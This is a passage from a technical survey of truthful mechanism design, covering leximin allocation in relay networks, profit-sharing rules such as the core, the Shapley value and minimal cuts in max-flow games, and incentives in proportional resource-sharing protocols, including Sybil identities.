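Leximin can also give agents no reason to hide what they could contribute when they exchange whole items. In *Pairwise kidney exchange*, Roth, Sönmez and Ünver (2005) studied patients who bring one or more willing donors, none of whom can donate to them. Two patients can exchange if each has a donor whose kidney suits the other, and only one donor per patient donates. Their egalitarian lottery makes patients' chances of a transplant as equal as possible without reducing the number of transplants, and patients do best by revealing all their donors.

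Suppose patient 1 can exchange with patient 2 or patient 3, but those two cannot exchange with each other. Patient 1 always gets a kidney, and the other two have a chance of 1/2 each. If patient 2 reveals another donor who makes an exchange with patient 3 possible, any two of the three patients can exchange, so each has a chance of 2/3. Patient 2 gains but patient 1 loses, so the lottery has own gains but not shared gains.

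Relayed traffic needs a different proof. If patient 2 hides a donor, some exchanges become impossible, and cancelling them would deprive the other patients of transplants too. But a user that hides bandwidth can give up some of its own download without affecting anyone else.

### Why leximin is truthful for relaying users

Suppose user $i$ has capacity $s_i$, reports $s_i' < s_i$, and gains. Let $o$ be the leximin outcome under the honest report and $o'$ the one under the false report. Both give every user at least the flow of its direct link. Let $m$ be the lowest utility at which the two outcomes differ:

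$$m = \min_{j:\ u_j(o) \ne u_j(o')} \min\big(u_j(o),\, u_j(o')\big).$$

Any user with utility below $m$ in one outcome has the same utility in the other. At least one user has utility exactly $m$ in one outcome and more in the other.

First suppose that one of these users, $k$, is worse off in $o'$. The centre can scale all flows in $o'$ by $1-t$ and all flows in $o$ by a small fraction $t$, then add them. The mixture respects every public limit and every other user's capacity, because both outcomes do. The traffic into user $i$'s machine is at most

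$$(1-t)s_i' + t s_i = s_i' + t(s_i - s_i').$$

This may exceed the reported capacity by up to $t(s_i - s_i')$. The centre removes the excess by cancelling that much of $i$'s own flow, all of which passes through $i$'s machine. User $i$ gained from the lie, so in $o'$ it is above both $m$ and its outside option, and it stays above both if $t$ is small enough.

User $k$ now has more than $m$. Nobody has fallen to $m$ or below, since the utility of every user except $i$ lies between its values in $o$ and $o'$. The new outcome is therefore feasible under the false report and better than $o'$ under leximin, which is a contradiction.

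In the remaining case, all users at $m$ in only one of the outcomes are better off in $o'$. Because the true capacity is larger than the reported one, $o'$ is also feasible under the honest report. Mixing a little of $o'$ into $o$ raises these users above $m$ and brings nobody else down to $m$ or below. The mixture is better than $o$ under leximin, which is again a contradiction. So no user can gain by hiding capacity.

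Like the proof for the priority mechanism, the argument relies on a user's ability to bear a small loss alone. But it compares the honest report directly with any lower one, so it doesn't need continuity in the report or a long series of small cuts. It needs convexity instead, which holds because files can travel over several routes at once.

A numerical example illustrates the first case. In the network of users A and B, both files have 12 units and both machines have capacity 7, so each user receives 4 units per second. Suppose A reports a capacity of 5 and the leximin outcome is claimed to be 4.5 for A and 1.5 for B. Combining nine tenths of this outcome with one tenth of the honest one gives 4.45 for A and 1.75 for B. A's machine would then take in 5.2 units, so the centre cancels 0.2 units of A's own flow. The result, 4.25 for A and 1.75 for B, is feasible and raises the lowest flow,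 so the claimed outcome was not leximin. The actual leximin outcome gives each user 3 units.

### What users gain over the 2015 mechanism

The answer to the open question is yes for relaying users. The 2015 mechanism gives each user the larger of its outside option and the max-min value, and leximin gives every user at least that much.

The difference can be large when files differ in size, as in the earlier example where A's file has 6 units, B's has 36, and B's machine has capacity 7.

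| A's report | 2015 mechanism, A and B | Leximin, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 and 3 | 1 and 3 |
| 5 | 1 and 5 | 1 and 5 |
| 6 | 1 and 5 | 2 and 5 |
| 7 | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |

B always waits longer than A, so both mechanisms give B as much as possible. The 2015 mechanism then limits A to the speed of its direct link, while leximin also gives A the capacity that B cannot use. When A reports 7, its waiting time falls from 6 seconds to 2.

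To compute the leximin flows, the centre first solves the linear program for the shortest maximum delay. It then fixes the users that cannot receive more without making someone wait longer than that maximum, and repeats this for the others. Each stage fixes at least one user, so there are at most $n$ stages. Users whose direct links already put them above the current level keep their guarantee until they are fixed at a later stage. Identifying the users to fix may require solving one more linear program per user, so leximin needs more computation than the 2015 mechanism but remains practical for networks of moderate size.

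### Groups under leximin

The proof also covers groups in which every liar gains. The centre cancels a little of each liar's own flow, which is possible because all of them have gained. The argument fails if some liars only break even, because they may already be at the lowest level or at their outside option.

It fails in the earlier network of four users with files of equal size, where user 4 can fetch 3 extra units and pass them to user 2 directly or to user 1 through user 3. Leximin gives users 1 and 2 a flow of 2.5 each and users 3 and 4 a flow of 1 each. If user 3 reports a capacity of 1, it cannot relay anything, so all 3 extra units go to user 2. User 2's flow rises to 4 and user 3 still receives 1, so the two gain as a group under the stronger standard definition. User 2 gains even if it doesn't know about the lie, so leximin does not meet Liu and colleagues' definition either.

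Leximin has the same weakness in some lotteries. In one of Kurokawa and colleagues' examples, a school that needs 2 classrooms claims to need 3. Its own chance stays at 1/4, but another school's chance rises from 1/2 to 5/8. Arbiv and Aumann (2022), in *Fair and Truthful Giveaway Lotteries*, found a similar case in which families of 9, 8, 5, 5, 4, 4, 2 and 1 members enter a lottery for 10 places, and each family wants to attend together. Leximin gives the single entrant a chance of 3/8 and the six largest families 1/4 each. If each family of five registers together with a family of four, the single entrant's chance rises to 3/4, while these four families keep their chance of 1/4.

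Arbiv and Aumann also construct a leximin lottery in which no group can misreport its families so that every member gains. They prove this by mixing the lottery from honest reports into the one from dishonest reports, much as in the proof for relaying users.

Leximin does not reward users for how much they relay. In the network of four users, user 4 relays 3 units but receives only what its direct link would deliver. A designer who wants to reward contributions can instead use proportional sharing, in which agents in a network divide their resources among their neighbours according to what those neighbours contribute. *Truthfulness of a Network Resource-Sharing Protocol* proves that this protocol is truthful.

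### Single routes

If each user must use a single route, convexity fails, and leximin may reward hiding. Suppose A and B again have files of 12 units, B's machine has capacity 7, and each user chooses between its direct link and the route through the other user.

If A reports 2, the best outcome is for B to use its direct link and A to download through B, which gives A 2 units and B 1. If A reports 3, the users can download through each other at 1.5 units each, which raises the lowest flow. A therefore loses half a unit by reporting the third unit of capacity. With several routes, the centre could mix the two outcomes, but here mixing would require B to use its direct link and the relay at the same time. The 2015 mechanism remains truthful because it gives A only 1 unit when A reports 2.

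### Owners who do not use their own relay

The proof also fails if an agent's own traffic does not pass through the capacity that agent can hide. In the earlier example of a relay and a link of capacity 1, agent 1 needs agent 2's relay to reach the link, while agent 2 reaches it directly. If agent 2 reports a relay capacity of 1, leximin gives each agent 0.5. If agent 2 closes the relay, agent 1 gets nothing and agent 2 gets 1.

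Mixing a tenth of the honest outcome into the dishonest one would give the agents 0.05 and 0.95, but it would also send 0.05 units through a relay with a reported capacity of zero. Cancelling agent 2's flow does not free any capacity there, so the centre would have to cancel agent 1's flow, which removes the improvement. Convexity still holds in this network, and larger reports only add feasible flows, but agent 2 cannot bear the loss alone.

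Separate limits for uploads and downloads cause the same problem. Suppose A's upload capacity is private and its download limit is public, as in the earlier example with two files of 12 units. The table adds a version of leximin that never gives A more than 4 units.

| Upload capacity A reports | Leximin, A and B | Leximin with A's flow capped at 4 | 2015 mechanism, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 and 1 | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 |
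| 2 | 5 and 3 | 4 and 3 | 3 and 3 |
| 3 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 | 4 and 4 |

If A can upload 4 units, ordinary leximin rewards it for reporting 2 or less. With the cap, A gets 4 units whatever it reports, so it has no reason to lie. The centre can compute the cap from public information, because 4 is what A would receive if its upload capacity were unlimited.

The capped rule still wastes a unit when A reports 2 or less, but no truthful max-min rule can avoid this. When A reports 4, the only max-min outcome gives both users 4 units, so a truthful rule cannot give A more than 4 units when A reports less. When A reports 2, B therefore cannot receive more than 3 units, and one of the eight units the machines could carry goes unused. The 2015 mechanism wastes 2 units when A reports 2 and 4 units when A reports zero.

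## Networks in which extra capacity can hurt its owner, 2022 to 2026

Unlike the users of the relay network, who want data, the link owners in *Mechanism Design in Max-Flows* (Huang, Mei and colleagues, 2025) want a share of the profit from what the network carries. Each link has a different owner, and only the owner knows its capacity. Goods flow from one source to one sink at no cost, and each unit that arrives earns one unit of profit. After the owners report their capacities, a centre sends the largest flow the reported capacities allow and divides the profit among the owners. As in Liu and colleagues' model, owners can understate their capacities but not overstate them, and hidden capacity is worth nothing.

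A larger report never reduces the profit. If the centre may discard some of the profit, larger reports only add possible payoffs, so the environment is resource-monotone. The 2015 max-min mechanism would then give all owners equal shares. That is truthful, and it wastes nothing because the centre can give any part of the profit to any owner. But three owners who could earn the whole profit by themselves would have to share it with a fourth, so they might prefer to leave and run their own network.

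### Payoffs that no coalition can improve on

Let $v(S)$ be the largest flow that a coalition $S$ can send over its own links, and let $N$ be the set of all owners. A list of payoffs $x$ is in the core if

$$\sum_{i \in N} x_i = v(N) \quad \text{and} \quad \sum_{i \in S} x_i \ge v(S) \ \text{ for every coalition } S .$$

Under a core payoff, no coalition can earn more by leaving. To find one, the centre can choose a minimum cut, pay each link in it its capacity, and pay the other links nothing. These payments add up to the maximum flow. Any coalition's links in the cut also separate source from sink in the network made up of that coalition's links alone, so their total capacity, which the coalition receives, is at least the flow it could send alone.

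Huang and colleagues use a network of four links to show that no rule that always selects a core payoff is truthful. Links 1 and 2 run side by side from the source to a middle node, and links 3 and 4 run side by side from there to the sink. Link 1 has capacity 2 and the others have capacity 1, so the maximum flow is 2.

Links 1, 3 and 4 can send both units without link 2, so owner 2 gets nothing in the core. Links 2 and 3 can send one unit by themselves, so owner 3 must get at least 1. The same is true of owner 4. These two shares use up the profit, so the only core payoff is (0, 0, 1, 1).

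Now suppose owner 1 reports a capacity of 1. Links 1 and 3 together can send one unit, and so can links 2 and 4. The total is still 2, so each pair gets exactly 1. The same holds for the pairs (1, 4) and (2, 3). The core payoffs are therefore $(a, a, 1-a, 1-a)$, for any $a$ from 0 to 1.

If the rule sets $a > 0$, owner 1 gains by hiding one unit. If it sets $a = 0$, owners 3 and 4 get 1 each, and the mirror-image argument applies to owner 3. When link 3 is the one with capacity 2, its owner gets 0 by reporting the true capacity and 1 by hiding a unit.

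The extra unit hurts its owner because it makes capacity plentiful on the source's side, much as a seller's extra goods lowered the price in the market for $x$. That seller had to reduce trade to raise the price, but here the flow is 2 whether or not owner 1 hides a unit, so the lie only changes who gets the profit.

The set of core payoffs does not grow with the reports. An equal division is in the core when owner 1 reports 1 unit, but not when owner 1 reports 2. A centre that accepts only core payoffs therefore loses options when an owner reports more, even though the network can still carry everything it could before.

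### Comparison with Braess's paradox

Huang and colleagues compare the example to Braess's paradox, in which a new road makes everyone's journey longer. Suppose 60 drivers choose between two routes. Each route has a wide road that takes 65 minutes and a narrow road that takes one minute for each driver on it. The narrow road comes first on one route and last on the other. The drivers split evenly, so each journey takes 95 minutes.

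The city then opens a shortcut that takes no time to drive, from the end of the first narrow road to the start of the second. A narrow road never takes more than 60 minutes, so every driver now uses both narrow roads, and each journey takes 120 minutes.

Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows down traffic as a whole, cannot occur in series-parallel networks, which consist of smaller networks joined end to end or side by side. The four links form such a network, yet extra capacity can still hurt its owner. This harm also differs from the harm in Braess's paradox because other owners gain what owner 1 loses.

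### The Shapley value

The Shapley value is truthful, though its payoffs may lie outside the core. Imagine that the owners join the network one by one in a random order, and that each receives the amount by which it raises the maximum flow. The Shapley value is an owner's average over all orders. With $n$ owners, it is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{(|S|-1)!\,(n-|S|)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})\big),$$

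where the fraction is the probability that owner $i$ joins immediately after the other members of $S$.

If owner $i$ reports more capacity, $v(S)$ rises or stays the same, because every flow that fitted before still fits. The value $v(S \setminus \{i\})$ does not change, because it involves only the other owners' links. Every term in the sum therefore rises or stays the same, so the owner has no reason to hide capacity.

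In the four-link example, owner 1 gets 1/2 by reporting 1 unit. Reporting 2 units increases the flow owner 1 adds, from 1 unit to 2, only when owner 1 joins after owners 3 and 4 but before owner 2. That happens in 2 of the 24 orders, so honestly reporting 2 units raises the payoff by 1/12, to 7/12.

### Dividing the profit among minimal cuts

Huang and colleagues propose another truthful rule. They call a cut minimal if removing any link from it would reopen a path from source to sink, whereas a minimum cut has the smallest total capacity. An owner can change which cuts are minimum by reporting less capacity, but the minimal cuts depend only on the network's layout.

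The mechanism first pays every link that runs directly from source to sink its reported capacity and removes it. Let $F$ be the maximum flow in the remaining network, $\mathcal{M}$ the set of its minimal cuts, $c_i$ the reported capacity of link $i$, and $c(M)$ the total reported capacity of cut $M$. Each cut gets an equal part of $F$ and divides it in proportion to capacity:

$$p_i = \frac{F}{|\mathcal{M}|} \sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}:\, i \in M} \frac{c_i}{c(M)} .$$

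If owner $i$ reports more capacity, neither $F$ nor $i$'s share of any cut can fall. The number of cuts stays the same, so $p_i$ cannot fall. The owner of a direct link receives its reported capacity, so it has no reason to hide capacity either.

The four links have two minimal cuts, {1, 2} and {3, 4}, and each cut gets one unit of profit. Owner 1 gets 2/3 by reporting 2 units of capacity and 1/2 by reporting 1.

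| Rule | Payoffs if owner 1 reports 2 | Payoffs if owner 1 reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Core, choosing $a = 1/2$ | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 each |
| Shapley value | 7/12, 1/4, 7/12, 7/12 | 1/2 each |
| Minimal cuts | 2/3, 1/3, 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2 each |
| Equal shares | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |

Under the Shapley value and the minimal-cut mechanism, owner 2 gains when owner 1 hides a unit. Both rules therefore have own gains but not shared gains, and neither meets Liu and colleagues' demanding definition of group strategy-proofness.

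Both also give some coalitions a reason to leave. Under the minimal-cut mechanism, owners 1, 3 and 4 together get 5/3 when everyone is honest, although they could earn 2 without owner 2. A rule that avoided this problem in every network would always produce payoffs in the core, and no truthful rule can do that.

Without the separate payment for direct links, an owner could get less than it would earn alone. Suppose a direct link of capacity 1 runs alongside a route of two links with capacities 1 and 2. The maximum flow is 2, and each of the two minimal cuts contains the direct link and one of the others. The formula would give the direct link's owner $1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6$, less than the 1 it could earn by itself.

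Huang and colleagues leave open whether a centre can compute the payoffs efficiently. Listing all minimal cuts is impractical in large networks. If a network has 20 separate routes of two links each, a minimal cut contains one link from every route, so there are $2^{20}$ minimal cuts, or more than a million.

### Splitting, merging and effects on others

An owner might also divide a link into two parallel links, or two owners might merge theirs. Under equal shares, owner 1 could split the link of capacity 2 into two links of capacity 1. Five links would then share the profit, and owner 1 would get 0.8 instead of 0.5.

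Under the Shapley value, an owner can gain from either move. Suppose several parallel links, each with a capacity of at least 1, feed a single exit link of capacity 1. The owner of a parallel link adds to the flow only by joining second, right after the owner of the exit link.

- **Splitting:** With five parallel links, the probability of joining second after the exit's owner is $1/6 \times 1/5 = 1/30$. If one owner has capacity 2 and splits it, the two new links earn $2 \times 1/7 \times 1/6 = 1/21$.
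- **Merging:** With two parallel links, each earns 1/6. If their owners merge them, the combined link earns 1/2.

Splitting a link into two parallel links, or merging two parallel links into one, changes nothing under the minimal-cut mechanism, because parallel links belong to the same minimal cuts and their combined share of each cut stays the same.

A third question is whether more capacity on one link hurts the owners of others. In the four-link network, let links 2, 3 and 4 keep capacity 1 while link 1 grows:

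| Capacity of link 1 | Maximum flow | Owner 2, Shapley value | Owner 2, minimal cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 7/12 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/4 | 1/3 |

As link 1's capacity rises from 0.5 to 1, the flow grows, but owner 2's Shapley value falls because link 1 already fills more of the exit when owner 2 joins after only owner 1 and one of the exit links. Huang and colleagues prove that under the minimal-cut mechanism, extra capacity never hurts other owners as long as it increases the flow. Above 1, extra capacity adds no flow but gives link 1 a larger share of its cut, and owner 2 loses under both rules.

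Core rules fail this test too. If link 1 has no capacity, the core gives owner 2 the whole profit of 1. Once link 1 has capacity 1, owner 2 gets $a$. Owner 2 avoids a loss only if $a = 1$, but then owner 4 loses in the same way when link 3's capacity grows.

| Property | Core | Shapley value | Minimal cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding capacity never pays | No | Yes | Yes |
| Every link on some route earns something | No | Yes | Yes |
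| Splitting a link never pays | For some rules | No | Yes |
| Merging parallel links never pays | For some rules | No | Yes |
| Growth that raises the flow hurts no other owner | No | No | Yes |

One core rule that withstands splitting and merging pays the links in the minimum cut nearest to the source. This rule is particularly bad for truthfulness. In the four-link example, owner 1 receives a payment of 1 when reporting one unit of capacity, but nothing when reporting two.

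### The fairest core payoff is hard to find

A centre that knew all capacities might still want the most equal payoff in the core. Gangam, Garg and colleagues (2026) prove in *Equitable Core Imputations for Max-Flow, MST and b-Matching Games* that finding a core payoff whose lowest share is as high as possible is NP-hard in max-flow games. Finding the leximin core payoff is therefore also NP-hard. Gangam, Taherijam and Vazirani (2025) prove the same in *On the Core of the b-Matching Game* for two-sided markets in which each agent can make several deals.

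Gangam, Garg and colleagues study a subset of the core payoffs called the Owen set. Each payoff in this set comes from a minimum cut or a weighted mixture of minimum cuts, and each link earns its capacity times the total weight of the cuts that contain it. They compute the leximin payoff within this set in time proportional to $mn^2$, for $m$ links and $n$ nodes.

The restriction can make the result much less equal. Suppose a link of capacity 10 leads to two parallel links, each of capacity 1. The only minimum cut consists of the two small links, so the Owen set contains only (0, 1, 1), which gives the large link's owner nothing even though nobody can send anything without that link. The core also contains an equal division, with 2/3 for each owner.

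Leximin is still not truthful under this restriction. With four links of capacity 1, the Owen set is the whole core, and leximin gives each owner 1/2. If link 1 instead has capacity 2, its owner gets nothing. Gangam, Garg and colleagues observe that only links that are full in every maximum flow have bargaining power. Link 1 has spare capacity in the second case, but hiding one unit makes it full in every maximum flow and raises its owner's share from 0 to 1/2.

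### Proportional sharing between neighbours

All these rules need a centre that collects reports and knows the layout. File-sharing systems such as BitTorrent work without one, because users send data to those who send data to them. In the proportional sharing protocol, a mathematical version of this idea, agent $v$ has $w_v$ units of a resource and first divides them equally among its neighbours. After that, it rewards each neighbour in proportion to what that neighbour sent in the previous round:

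$$x_{vu}(t+1) = \frac{x_{uv}(t)}{\sum_k x_{kv}(t)}\; w_v ,$$

where $x_{vu}(t)$ is the amount that $v$ sends to $u$ in round $t$. An agent's utility is the total it receives. It needs to know only what its own neighbours sent, and its report is simply the amount it makes available.

Wu and Zhang proved in 2007 that these amounts converge to a market equilibrium, in which all agents sell their own resource and buy from their neighbours. *A Polynomial Time Algorithm for Fair Resource Allocation in Resource Exchange* (Yan and Zhu, 2019) shows how to compute this equilibrium directly. Each group of agents has a ratio, which is the total resources of its members' neighbours divided by the group's own resources. The method finds the group $B$ with the lowest ratio $\alpha$, choosing the largest such group if several tie, and removes it along with its neighbours $C$. It then repeats these steps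 with the remaining agents.

In equilibrium, members of $B$ trade only with members of $C$. Each member of $B$ receives $\alpha$ units per unit it contributes, and each member of $C$ receives $1/\alpha$. Yan and Zhu prove that this allocation is also leximin when the centre compares agents by what they receive per unit contributed.

Suppose agents A, B, C and D stand in a row, and each can trade only with its neighbors. A has 1 unit, C has 4 and D has 1. The table shows what each agent receives for different contributions by B.

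| B contributes | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 3.33 | 2.4 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 |

B never loses by contributing more, but D does, because B and D compete for what C has to offer.

### Why hiding resources does not pay

*Truthfulness of a Network Resource-Sharing Protocol* proves that agents can't gain by contributing less than they have, cutting links to neighbours, or doing both. The groups in the equilibrium may offer a short proof for the case of hidden resources.

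The members of $B$ together receive everything that $C$ contributes, in proportion to their own contributions. If agent $v$ belongs to $B$, it therefore receives

$$U_v = \frac{w_v}{w(B)}\; w(C),$$

where $w(B)$ and $w(C)$ are the groups' total contributions. As long as the groups stay the same, a larger $w_v$ raises $v$'s share of a fixed amount. The same argument works for members of $C$, with the roles reversed. If $\alpha = 1$, both groups consist of all the remaining agents, and each agent receives exactly what it contributes.

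The groups can change as $v$ contributes more, but these changes do not make $v$'s utility jump, because groups split or merge only when their ratios are equal. In the row of four agents, until B contributes 0.25 units, it trades only with A and receives A's whole unit. Above that, all four agents form one pair of groups, and B receives $5w_B/(w_B+1)$, which also equals 1 at 0.25. The groups change only finitely many times, so an agent's utility never falls as its contribution rises. As in the priority mechanism, continuity in the report connects the separate steps of the proof.

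This equilibrium is Walrasian, but agents here cannot gain by destroying goods the way the seller of $x$ did. An agent values every unit from its neighbours equally, however much it already has, and an extra unit never makes its owner worse off.

Cutting a link changes the network, so an argument based on gradual changes in contributions does not cover it. Xiang Yan (2015), in *Can Bandwidth Sharing Be Truthful?*, compares the groups before and after the cut to prove that an agent never gains from it. For example, when B contributes 4 units, it exchanges 1 unit with A and 3 with C. If B cuts its link to A, it sends all 4 units to C, who also receives 1 from D. C then divides its own 4 units between B and D in the ratio 4 to 1, so B gets 3.2 units instead of 4.

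### False identities

An agent can still gain by pretending to be several agents, which is called a Sybil attack. Suppose B has 4 units and appears as two agents, one that offers 0.1 units to A and one that offers 3.9 to C. A has no other neighbour, so it sends its whole unit in return for 0.1. C divides its 4 units in the ratio 3.9 to 1 and sends B about 3.18. B therefore receives about 4.18 units instead of 4.

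An agent with one identity that follows the protocol has to repay A in proportion to everything it receives. With two identities, B can underpay A while each identity follows the protocol.

Cheng, Deng and Li (2020), in *Limiting the Deviation Incentives in Resource Sharing Networks*, proved that an agent can at most triple its utility in this way. Cheng, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Tight Incentive Analysis on Sybil Attacks to Market Equilibrium of Resource Exchange*, lowered the limit to a factor of two and showed that no smaller limit holds for all networks.
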